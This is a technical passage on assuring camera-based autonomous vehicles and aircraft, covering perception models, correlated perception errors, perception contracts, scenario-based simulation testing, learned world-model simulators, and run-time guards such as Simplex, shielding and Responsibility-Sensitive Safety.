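Katz and colleagues replace the camera with a second neural network. Their example is a small aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s. A camera on its wing takes pictures, and a network uses them to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple formula turns these two estimates into a steering angle. The method works as follows:

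1. Katz and colleagues collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with the aircraft's true position and heading, and reduce them to 8 × 16 pixels.
2. They train a generator, a network that draws a plausible image for any given position and heading. Two extra inputs account for other variation, such as which part of a dashed line is visible.
3. They attach the generator to the perception network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
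4. They divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculates the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
5. From those angles and the equations of motion, they calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

The result covers every image that the generator can draw within the set limits. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a fairly small heading error, it stays on the runway. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight, it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis is inconclusive for some starting points near the edge where the aircraft points outwards.

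Whether this applies to the real aircraft depends on the generator. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could draw. The worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the training images came from a simulator and all showed the same 200 m of one runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. A good match with the training images cannot show that the generator covers a wet runway or one with fresh skid marks.

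The calculations themselves have become much easier. A benchmark in the 2026 competition used this combined network to test whether the controller stays within stated margins of a simpler linear approximation, and nine tools solved all 60 problems.

Another benchmark resembles the two-car example. A generator, which serves as a model of the camera, draws a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved that the estimate stayed within its permitted range in eight cases, found violations in 12 and left one undecided. A violation may mean that the second network misjudged a correct picture, or that the generator drew the car in the wrong place. Engineers need a way to tell which of these faults they have found.

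### Replacing perception with its error rates

Boeing's experimental system for keeping aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway uses a perception network called TaxiNet. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error, rather than modelling the images.

To build the table, they sort the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. They then run TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing, for which the true values are known, and count its answers. These are the results for heading:

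| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues combine these probabilities with the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's movement to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

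The published probabilities show how perception errors lead to a failure. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. There is about a 27% chance that the controller turns it right, mostly because TaxiNet wrongly reports a left heading. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. From this position, there is about a 3.7% chance that further errors make the controller turn right again, beyond the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1% chance of failure within two decisions.

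Engineers can use this estimate to compare designs, but it is not realistic for Boeing's aircraft, because the model has only three headings and a single turn moves the aircraft from one to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a run-time guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns that tend to accompany errors. About 82% of the images pass this check, and TaxiNet's accuracy on heading is 76% for those images, compared with 70% for all images. With the guard, the same two-decision calculation gives a failure probability of about 0.4%.

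The method needs only test results developers usually already have, and it does not become harder as the network grows. The model checker took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. Because the probabilities come from a limited number of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, but they could not do this for more than four steps within a two-hour limit.

The method also relies on two strong assumptions. One is that the test images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, which raises the problem of the operational profile again. The other is that the network's error on the picture taken at each step is independent of its error on the one before, given the aircraft's true position and heading.

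The guard relies on the same assumption. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. If each image has an independent 18% chance of failing, the probability of ten consecutive failures is about 3 in 100 million. But when the first image fails because the sun is shining into the lens, the next nine will probably fail too.

### When errors come in runs

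Suppose a car's camera network misreads 2% of frames, and the car crashes only if it misreads three in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability for any three consecutive frames is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 8 × 10⁻⁶

Now suppose that after one misread frame, the next is also misread with probability 0.9, because the same trailer is still there in the same light. The probability becomes

0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162

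This is about 2,000 times higher. At ten frames per second, a run of at least three misreads would begin about once every three and a half hours if errors were independent, but about once a minute if they clustered in this way. A test on shuffled images would give an error rate of 2% in both cases, so it could not distinguish a car that rarely crashed from one that crashed often.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with one cause of such runs. It divides the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate table for each. The analysis can then follow an aircraft through 20 steps in the dark. For comparison, it also includes a pooled model that samples the lighting again at every step, so the scene can change between bright and dark from one frame to the next.

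The difference can be large. If 10% of driving is in the dark, where the network misreads 18.2% of frames, and it misreads only 0.2% in daylight, the overall error rate is still 2%. But even if errors are independent within each kind of lighting, the probability of three misreads in a row is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, or 75 times the pooled figure. Nearly all of this risk is in the dark, so excluding night driving from the ODD might be enough.

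Separate tables help only with causes that someone has thought of and recorded. If the network misreads flat trailers in any light, splitting the tables by brightness will not reveal the consecutive errors behind each trailer. Engineers can also estimate from recorded drives how likely one error is to follow another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its model of perception from sample runs that each pair the vehicle's true path with its estimated one. It then checks whether the resulting safety guarantee still holds where the system is deployed. Whole runs preserve the sequences of errors that a shuffled collection of images loses, though a model may still discard them when it simplifies the data.

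### Contracts that bound the error

Engineers can avoid the question of independence if they can show that the system is safe for any sequence of errors within a certain limit. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a limit a perception contract. In Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, the contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of readings that perception may report, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

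- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the claim covers, the actual reading lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its safety requirement whenever every reading lies in M(x), whichever readings these are.

For the two cars, a contract might state that the reported gap is always within 10% of the true gap. If the controller keeps the reported gap at 22 m or more, the true gap is at least 22/1.1 = 20 m, as the stopping-distance proof requires. Engineers can prove this without looking inside the camera network. The proof holds whether large errors occur in isolated frames or in consecutive ones, because it assumes the worst permitted reading in every frame.

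The two conditions are in tension because, as with any safe approximation, a looser contract is easier for the network to meet but leaves the controller less room to act safely. Li and colleagues' algorithm searches for a contract that satisfies both. It samples states and environments, runs perception on them, and fits a typical reading for each state and a margin around it that contains a chosen share of the samples. If the system is not provably safe with that contract, the algorithm narrows the range of states and environments and repeats. Under certain assumptions, it ends with either a contract that proves the requirement or a counterexample.

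They applied this to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, from 2,300 m out, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. For both, they found a set of environmental conditions in which the system met its requirement, given the contract. For the aircraft they also found counterexamples, and their method can flag conditions such as a low sun as potentially unsafe. The output therefore partly describes the ODD, which engineers would otherwise have to define by judgement.

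The weak point is conformance, which Li and colleagues can only estimate from samples. If a share p̂ of n random samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With about 23,000 samples and δ = 0.01, the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured one. Reducing that margin to 0.01 of a percentage point would take about 230 million samples. Strictly, the formula also applies only to a contract fixed before sampling. But the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a careful assessor would test it again on new ones.

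Even 99% conformance leaves a large gap in the argument. A landing with 1,000 readings would include about ten outside the contract, and the safety proof does not cover a landing with even one. Those ten readings may also occur close together, for example as the aircraft turns into the sun. The system may well tolerate a few bad readings, but engineers would have to show this separately. The contract thus removes the need to assume independence only for errors within its limit.

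*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts while the car drives. The car does not know its true state, so the method uses the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced the current reading. With the 10% contract, a reported gap of 22 m means the true gap could be anywhere from 20 to 24.4 m. The car then acts as if the most dangerous of these possibilities were true.

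Miao and colleagues tested this in simulation on a cruise control system that uses cameras to follow the lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They took 45 scenarios in various kinds of weather where perception errors had led to a safety violation. Their correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73%, and lengthened the journeys in the corrected scenarios by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to a contract that did not fully conform, meaning that the true state could lie outside the range the car treated as possible, so even its worst-case assumption was too optimistic. The range comes from another neural network, which Miao and colleagues trained on examples of readings and true states. That network's accuracy in unfamiliar conditions therefore needs its own evidence, just as the camera network's does.

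## Simulators and scenario models as test environments

A proof about a camera-based driving system needs a simplified substitute for the camera or for the errors of the neural network that processes its images. In a test, engineers can run the unmodified network in a simulator with the rest of the car's software. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using a simulator: exhaustive testing on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous, while simulation lets engineers study rare and critical situations safely. Someone still has to choose the situations, and a formal model of the environment can generate them.

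### A scenario as a probability distribution

Engineers describe test situations at four levels of detail, which Ničković traces to the PEGASUS research project. For two cars, a functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "the car ahead brakes hard". An abstract scenario expresses the same relations in a form software can process. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a starting gap between 22 and 40 m, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so a simulator can run it.

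Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, produces concrete scenarios by drawing values at random. The first version, which Fremont and Yue (2018) presented in *Scenic*, described still scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *Scenic*, added road users that act over time. A simplified program for an emergency stop might look like this:

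```
behavior BrakeHard():
    strength = Range(0.5, 1)
    while True:
        take SetBrakeAction(strength)

ego = Car with speed 20, with behavior FollowLeader
leader = Car ahead of ego by Range(22, 40), with speed 20,
    with behavior BrakeHard,
    with model Uniform(SALOON, FLAT_TRAILER)
```

"ego" is the car under test, and "FollowLeader" stands for its driving software. For each run, Scenic samples a gap, a braking strength between half and full, and one of two kinds of leading vehicle. It discards any sample in which vehicles overlap or leave the road, and engineers can add other conditions, such as a straight road. At every time step, Scenic sends the leader's braking command to the simulator. The simulator calculates the motion and renders the next camera image, and the software of the car under test responds to it.

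Road users can also react to the car under test. In an example from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a badly parked car pulls into the lane as the other car approaches. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write such scenario programs. An engineer would need to check these programs, because one that puts a trailer in the wrong lane may still run but will test a different scenario.

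### Scoring a run and searching for a worse one

To judge each run, engineers write the safety requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For the two cars, it could be

G(gap > 2 m)

where G means "at every moment". A monitoring program then calculates a score, called the robustness and written ρ. For this rule, ρ is the smallest gap during the run minus 2 m. A positive score means that the car kept to the rule, and a negative score means that it broke it.

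Suppose the follower always brakes at 8 m/s². Its software needs 1 second to react to a saloon but 1.25 seconds to react to a flat trailer, which the camera network recognises late. Four runs from 20 m/s would give these results:

| Starting gap | Leader's braking | Leading vehicle | Smallest gap | Score ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 4 m/s² | Saloon | 26 m | 24 |
| 30 m | 8 m/s² | Saloon | 10 m | 8 |
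| 26 m | 8 m/s² | Saloon | 6 m | 4 |
| 26 m | 8 m/s² | Flat trailer | 1 m | −1 |

At 20 m/s, the extra quarter of a second costs 5 m, and the last run breaks the rule without a collision.

The scores show that harder braking and smaller gaps bring the car closer to a violation, whereas a pass-or-fail result would be the same for the first three runs. A search program can therefore use the scores to choose which scenarios to try next. *VERIFAI* describes several such searches. One, the cross-entropy method, might run 100 scenarios, keep the ten with the lowest scores, make values like theirs more probable, and repeat. Engineers call this falsification because the program tries to show that the safety claim is false. The toolkit stores the failures in a table, where engineers can look for common features.

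One of these searches involved a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when they were less than 15 m away. The program varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, a combination few engineers would have thought to test by hand, and that the car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

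Scenario programs can also help to explain a failure. Fremont and colleagues took an image in which a network had mistaken one car for three, and varied one aspect of the scene at a time. Changing the car's model and colour helped a good deal, while changing the background helped much less. Further variations showed that the network had trouble with cars close to the camera. Replacing 10% of the training images with images of close-up cars raised the share of the network's detections that were correct from 82.9% to 87.4%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread image instead lowered that share to 78.7%.

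In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues tested a driving program that turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. The two cars had to stay more than 5 m apart. They broke this rule in about 21% of the 2,000 runs on one map and about 17% of the 2,000 runs on another. These figures do not estimate how often the program would fail in traffic, because the researchers included a driver who ignored the light in every run.

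Engineers can correct for such choices if they know how common each situation is. The camera network misjudges one flat trailer in a hundred, which amounts to one leading vehicle in 100,000 on the test roads. If half the simulated leading vehicles are flat trailers, a thousand runs produce about five errors, whereas ordinary traffic would take about 100,000 encounters to produce one. But the correction can be no more accurate than the operational profile it uses. An active search makes the correction harder because it changes the sampling probabilities as it runs. If the search finds no failures, engineers cannot conclude that failures are rare, because it may have concentrated on the wrong part of the scenario.

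### Replaying simulated tests on a real track

These results are useful only if the simulator resembles the road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues investigated this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. They made a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

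The rule was that the centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, which is only 0.4 m more than the distance from the car's centre to its front bumper. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases broke the rule. The researchers chose seven cases to replay on the track, with a motorised platform pulling a pedestrian dummy, and ran them 23 times in total:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
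|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track results matched the simulation in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) of the cases that were unsafe in simulation and 14 of 15 runs (93.3%) of the safe ones. In one run, the car braked, inched forward repeatedly while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce such a clear separation less than 1% of the time, so the simulator had some predictive value. But with so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and from about 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones. Repeated runs of the same case are probably not independent, which makes the uncertainty larger.

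For assurance, the simulated passes matter more than the failures, because nobody would normally investigate a pass. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 passing cases would break the rule on the track, about 85 of them would be unsafe, compared with about 16 of the 26 or so simulated failures. The true number of unsafe passes is probably much lower, because the researchers chose three of the five safe cases from near the failures. Still, 15 runs are too few to rule out that the simulator missed most of the dangerous cases.

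Individual distances often differed widely between simulation and track. In one case the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but on the track it once came within 1.94 m. To find out how much of this difference came from the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs, measured the dummy's actual movements, and re-simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest mismatch in position or time. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by about 1 to 4.

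If engineers could show that the distance between simulation and reality never exceeded some limit, any test passed in simulation by more than that limit would also be passed on the track. None of the safe cases had a margin above 3.45 m, and every measured distance was larger than that. Fremont and colleagues conclude that they could use their simulator to find useful tests but not to provide guarantees about the real car.

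Their study covers one scenario and software from 2019. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites a later comparison by Andrea Stocco and colleagues, who tested a small-scale physical car and its digital copy. They found that important differences remained even when the copy was faithful, although some test results carried over. Track comparisons are scarce partly because they are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the equipment, and another half day for around 25 runs.

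### Simulators that learn from video

In these experiments, programmers wrote the simulator's rules of motion and its graphics. Developers now also use simulators that are neural networks trained on video. Such a network takes recent camera images and the car's next action, and generates the images the car's cameras would record next.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data that match its own sensors. Engineers can change the car's driving, the road layout, the traffic or the weather, or describe a whole scene in words for the model to generate. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. The company also uses the model to simulate what would have happened if its car had driven more confidently in a recorded situation. It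 calls the result a "more rigorous safety benchmark", but its announcement gives no figures for how often simulated outcomes match real ones.

The London company Wayve has a similar series of models. *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video from several cameras at once and can take in internal data from a separate driving model as well as a description of the scene. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve claims that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving and that the share of synthetic tests it rejects has fallen fivefold. EVMagz attributes the claim about real driving to early internal tests. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know how many tests Wayve compared and how often the car passed in simulation but failed on the road. In their DriveSafeSim project, Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether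 such models are suitable for formal safety evaluation.

Robotics has stronger published evidence. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's video generator Veo to test software that controls a two-armed robot. It compares Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots and reports that Veo accurately predicted which versions of the software would do better. Here too, the developer evaluated its own system, but outsiders can at least see what kind of evidence supports the result.

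A learned simulator is a learned component, so anyone who uses it as evidence has to justify confidence in it too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, note that a physics simulator may come with explicit validity conditions, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. They warn that realistic images can hide physical errors. A generated trailer might look convincing but stop in half the distance a real one needs.

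They also point out that a simulator used to evaluate a system should be sufficiently independent of it. Suppose the same videos trained both the camera network and the simulator, and contained hardly any low, flat trailers. The simulator might draw trailers with high sides, which the network would recognise easily. The car would pass the test because the simulator shared the network's gap in training data. Training the driving software in the simulator that later tests it could cause a similar problem. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses its model to train its driving software on rare cases. If it also tests the software there, the software may pass because it has learned to rely on the simulator's mistakes.

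### What would validate a simulator for a given purpose

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes matching each test case to equipment whose results are valid enough for it. A simulator may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

Engineers who only want to find faults can tolerate a fairly crude simulator, because they can check each simulated failure on a track or against recorded images, and a false alarm wastes some time. A 62.5% confirmation rate, like the one at GoMentum, would be quite good for this purpose, but engineers can infer little from it about faults that don't appear in simulation.

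Comparing two versions of the software requires more of the simulator. It must rank them correctly, although it can make both look somewhat too good or too bad. The robot trials provide the right kind of evidence that the ranking is correct, but they would not be enough to support a claim that the better version fails less than once in a thousand attempts.

To support a claim about failure rates, engineers also have to check the tests that the system passed in simulation. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of these would fail on the track, they would need to replay about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without a failure. At 25 runs a day, this would take an eight-person team 120 days. A developer with a large fleet, such as Waymo, could instead simulate its ordinary driving and compare the predicted number of injury crashes with the number on its record, which is roughly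 182 for Waymo. Agreement would be good evidence that the simulator predicts common kinds of crash accurately, but much weaker evidence that it does so for rare ones.

If the camera network is the main concern, engineers can photograph real scenes, reproduce them in the simulator, and compare the network's errors on the two sets of images. This comparison is more important than whether the simulated images look realistic to people. A small difference in texture that nobody notices could change the network's distance estimate, while an obviously artificial sky might not affect it.

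A learned simulator must also predict correctly what happens after the car acts. To test this, engineers could give it the first second of a recorded emergency stop that was not in its training data, along with the car's actual braking, and compare the predicted gap with the recorded one. If they can show that the error never exceeds 1 m in such stops, a simulated gap of 4 m means a real gap of at least 3 m, but a simulated gap of 0.5 m would not establish that the real car is safe.

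This method needs recordings of similar events, but Waymo promotes its model partly for events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers. The simulator is therefore hardest to validate for the events where it would be most useful. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Until that changes, a car's failure in a generated tornado may be worth investigating, but a pass is weak evidence that the car would be safe in a real one.

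### Scenarios that nobody modelled

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her too and came to a stop. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at about 7 mph (3 m/s) before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

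An ordinary collection of scenarios could easily miss this sequence, whatever Cruise had simulated beforehand. A search varies only what the scenario program contains, so if no program has one vehicle throw a pedestrian in front of another, no number of runs will produce that event. The simulator must also be able to represent a person underneath the car and keep running after the first impact.

The score could also miss the problem. Suppose engineers apply the rule G(gap > 2 m) to pedestrians. When the car touches someone, the gap is zero and the score is −2, and it remains −2 whether the car then stays still or drives on, because the smallest gap is the same. A search guided by this score would not favor runs in which the car drags someone. Engineers would need another rule, for example that the car must stay still after it has hit a person and stopped. If the score for that rule is the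 negative of the car's highest speed after that stop, in m/s, the Cruise crash would score about −3, and engineers could search for similar cases.

Search can still find unexpected combinations of things that engineers did include, as it did with the orange vehicle and the cones. Scenic can run several small scenarios at once or in sequence, so a pedestrian from one can meet a speeding car from another. Engineers can also start from a known accident. VerifAI's developers recreated a 2017 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit a self-driving car that it could not see behind stopped traffic. They varied the starting positions to work out how early a warning from the junction would have to arrive to prevent the collision. Engineers could use the same approach to generate many variants of the Cruise crash, but they could not have done so before it happened.

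To find such events in advance, engineers need hazard analysis as well as search. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many failures in complex systems come from unforeseen interactions, often because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly. They recommend methods such as System Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers ask when each control action would be dangerous. For "pull over after a collision", one answer is "when somebody is under the car". An analyst can reach that answer without imagining another driver's car throwing a pedestrian into the road. Engineers can then write the missing scenario and rule, and use search to vary how the person got there.

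## Checking actions against a model at run time

A guard checks each action the driving software proposes and can override it. It deals with whatever situation the car is in, whereas simulation and hazard analysis require engineers to think of situations in advance.

### One check, step by step

For the two cars, a guard might carry out this check every half second:

1. The driving software proposes an action, such as accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next half second.
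2. The guard reads the speeds and the gap from a local model and uses the domain model to predict the worst that could follow. It assumes that the leader brakes hard at once and that the follower completes the proposed action before it brakes.
3. The guard compares this prediction with a safety condition, which is that the follower can still stop behind the leader.
4. If the condition holds, the guard lets the action through. If not, it substitutes a fallback, such as braking.

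The safety condition has to cover more than the next half second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 mph two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. A guard therefore has to keep the car in states from which the fallback still works, and a car with weaker brakes has fewer such states.

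A guard can also monitor a human operator. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The guard's design does not depend on how the pilot or the driving software reaches a decision. Engineers can therefore change the driving software without verifying the guard again, which is an advantage when each update weakens the evidence from miles driven before it. Hobbs and colleagues add that, even with a guard, engineers still need some confidence in the software it checks.

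### Simplex and the aviation practice

Lui Sha pioneered this kind of design with the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller, which may be complex and needs no guarantee, and a high-assurance controller, which is simple enough to verify. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when the other one's actions might be unsafe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the module can also switch back once the system is safe and stable. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers on critical systems and updating them during operation. Researchers later applied it to deep-learning controllers.

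The switching rule is hard to design because the high-assurance controller cannot recover if the module switches too late, and the system loses performance unnecessarily if it switches too early. The exact boundary of the recoverable states is usually too complicated to calculate, so engineers use a cautious approximation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes three ways to do this. Engineers can derive formulas in advance, which are quick to evaluate but can be very cautious. They can have the system prove during operation that each situation is safe, which takes more computing time. They can also fix a simple region, such as an ellipsoid, from which they know the high-assurance controller can recover. Checking whether the system is inside this region is easy, but many recoverable states lie outside it.

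The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It covers ways to bound the behaviour of aircraft that contain "complex functions". Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 version as an industry endorsement of their approach, in which conventionally engineered components guard AI.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that this pattern is for functions that developers cannot get approved at the required level by the usual means. It adds that deciding when to switch can require judgement under uncertainty, so the decision logic may itself need machine learning. Assuring the guard is then at least as difficult as assuring the function it guards.

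### Computing a shield as a game

Engineers can also have a computer derive the switching rule from a formal model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Some of those trials will be dangerous without a guard, which the paper calls a shield.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank whose inflow valve the software learns to operate with as little energy as possible. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The computation works as follows:

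1. Engineers describe the tank and the rules as a finite set of states, which record matters such as the water level, the valve position and how recently the valve moved. This example has 602 states.
2. They treat the problem as a game. The controller chooses the valve position, and the environment chooses the flows within the stated ranges. The controller loses if it breaks a rule.
3. A program marks every state in which the controller has lost. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
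4. The shield allows an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever the environment does.

A tank holding 94 litres with the valve closed is still safe, but opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank. From 93 litres, the level can reach only 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds 3. These thresholds follow from the model, so nobody has to choose them.

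A shield can give the learning software a list of safe actions or correct its choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding only actions that could lead to a violation according to the model. But if the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, which the model rules out, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank. The game counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so the resulting shield does not guard against it.

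In simulation, a shielded car learned to drive around a block without crashing, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In another test, the software learned to play a submarine video game from images of the screen, but the shield got the oxygen level and other information directly from the simulator. The shield therefore had a perfect local model, which no guard on a real car has.

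The gaps between cars and their speeds vary continuously, so a game that models cars needs a state space divided into a grid of cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) constructs shields on such a grid and shows that their guarantees also hold for the original system. The number of cells grows quickly as cars are added. If the gap has 200 steps and each car's speed has 80, two cars need 1.28 million cells, and a third car, with its own gap and speed, raises this to about 20 billion. The paper therefore transforms the state space before dividing it, to make the computation more efficient.

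### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The safety condition for two cars in a lane is simple enough for people to work out by hand. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) does this for the company Mobileye, in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into mathematics. It is meant to ensure that a car does not cause a collision. It cannot ensure that the car is never in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

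For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- **v** and **u:** the speeds of the follower and the leader.
- **ρ:** the follower's response time.
- **a:** the most the follower might accelerate during that time.
- **b:** the least the follower will brake afterwards.
- **B:** the most the leader is assumed to brake.

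The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the leader's braking distance. With v = u = 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²,

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m

or about 40.4 m. The earlier figure of 20 m comes from the same formula with a one-second delay, no acceleration and braking at 8 m/s² for both cars. The required gap is now about twice as long, despite the shorter delay, because the follower brakes only half as hard.

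Under RSS, the follower has ρ seconds to respond when the gap becomes too small. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided the leader does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the same-lane part of RSS in a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, and proves that it prevents collisions.

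A guard can check a particular action by substituting the proposed acceleration for a. If the gap is 37 m, the guard rejects accelerating at 2 m/s², which requires 40.4 m, but allows holding a steady speed, which requires 35 m. A less restrictive guard would reduce the acceleration to about 0.75 m/s², the most that a 37 m gap allows, instead of braking. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change a proposed action only as much as safety requires. Some of these filters use control barrier functions, a technique that *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies to VISTA, an F-16 jet.

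The minimum gap also depends on what the follower assumes about other drivers. If the leader could brake at 10 m/s², the gap would be 45.4 m. With no limit on the leader's braking, the follower would have to treat every moving car as stationary and leave 65.4 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to help set such values. The domain model of an RSS guard therefore includes both physics and a policy decision about what one driver may expect of another.

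### When the guard's local model is wrong

Suppose the leader is a low, flat trailer 30 m ahead, and the camera network reports 45 m. The guard compares 45 m with the required 40.4 m and allows the follower to accelerate. If the trailer then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower only at 4 m/s², the follower hits it at about 9 m/s (33 km/h).

If the network misses the trailer completely, the local model has no leader, so the guard has no gap to check and will let the follower accelerate as if the lane were empty. A margin for measurement error does not help when a vehicle is missing from the model.

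Underestimating the gap causes needless interventions. If the true gap is 45 m and the network reports 38 m, the guard blocks an acceleration that would have been safe.

A guard also relies on its domain model, and run-time checks derived from a verified model can help detect when the domain model no longer matches road conditions. An error in the local model is harder to detect if the guard and the driving software both use that model, because the guard then repeats the driving software's mistake. The guard's ability to catch such errors therefore depends heavily on where its local model comes from.

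### Eight architectures

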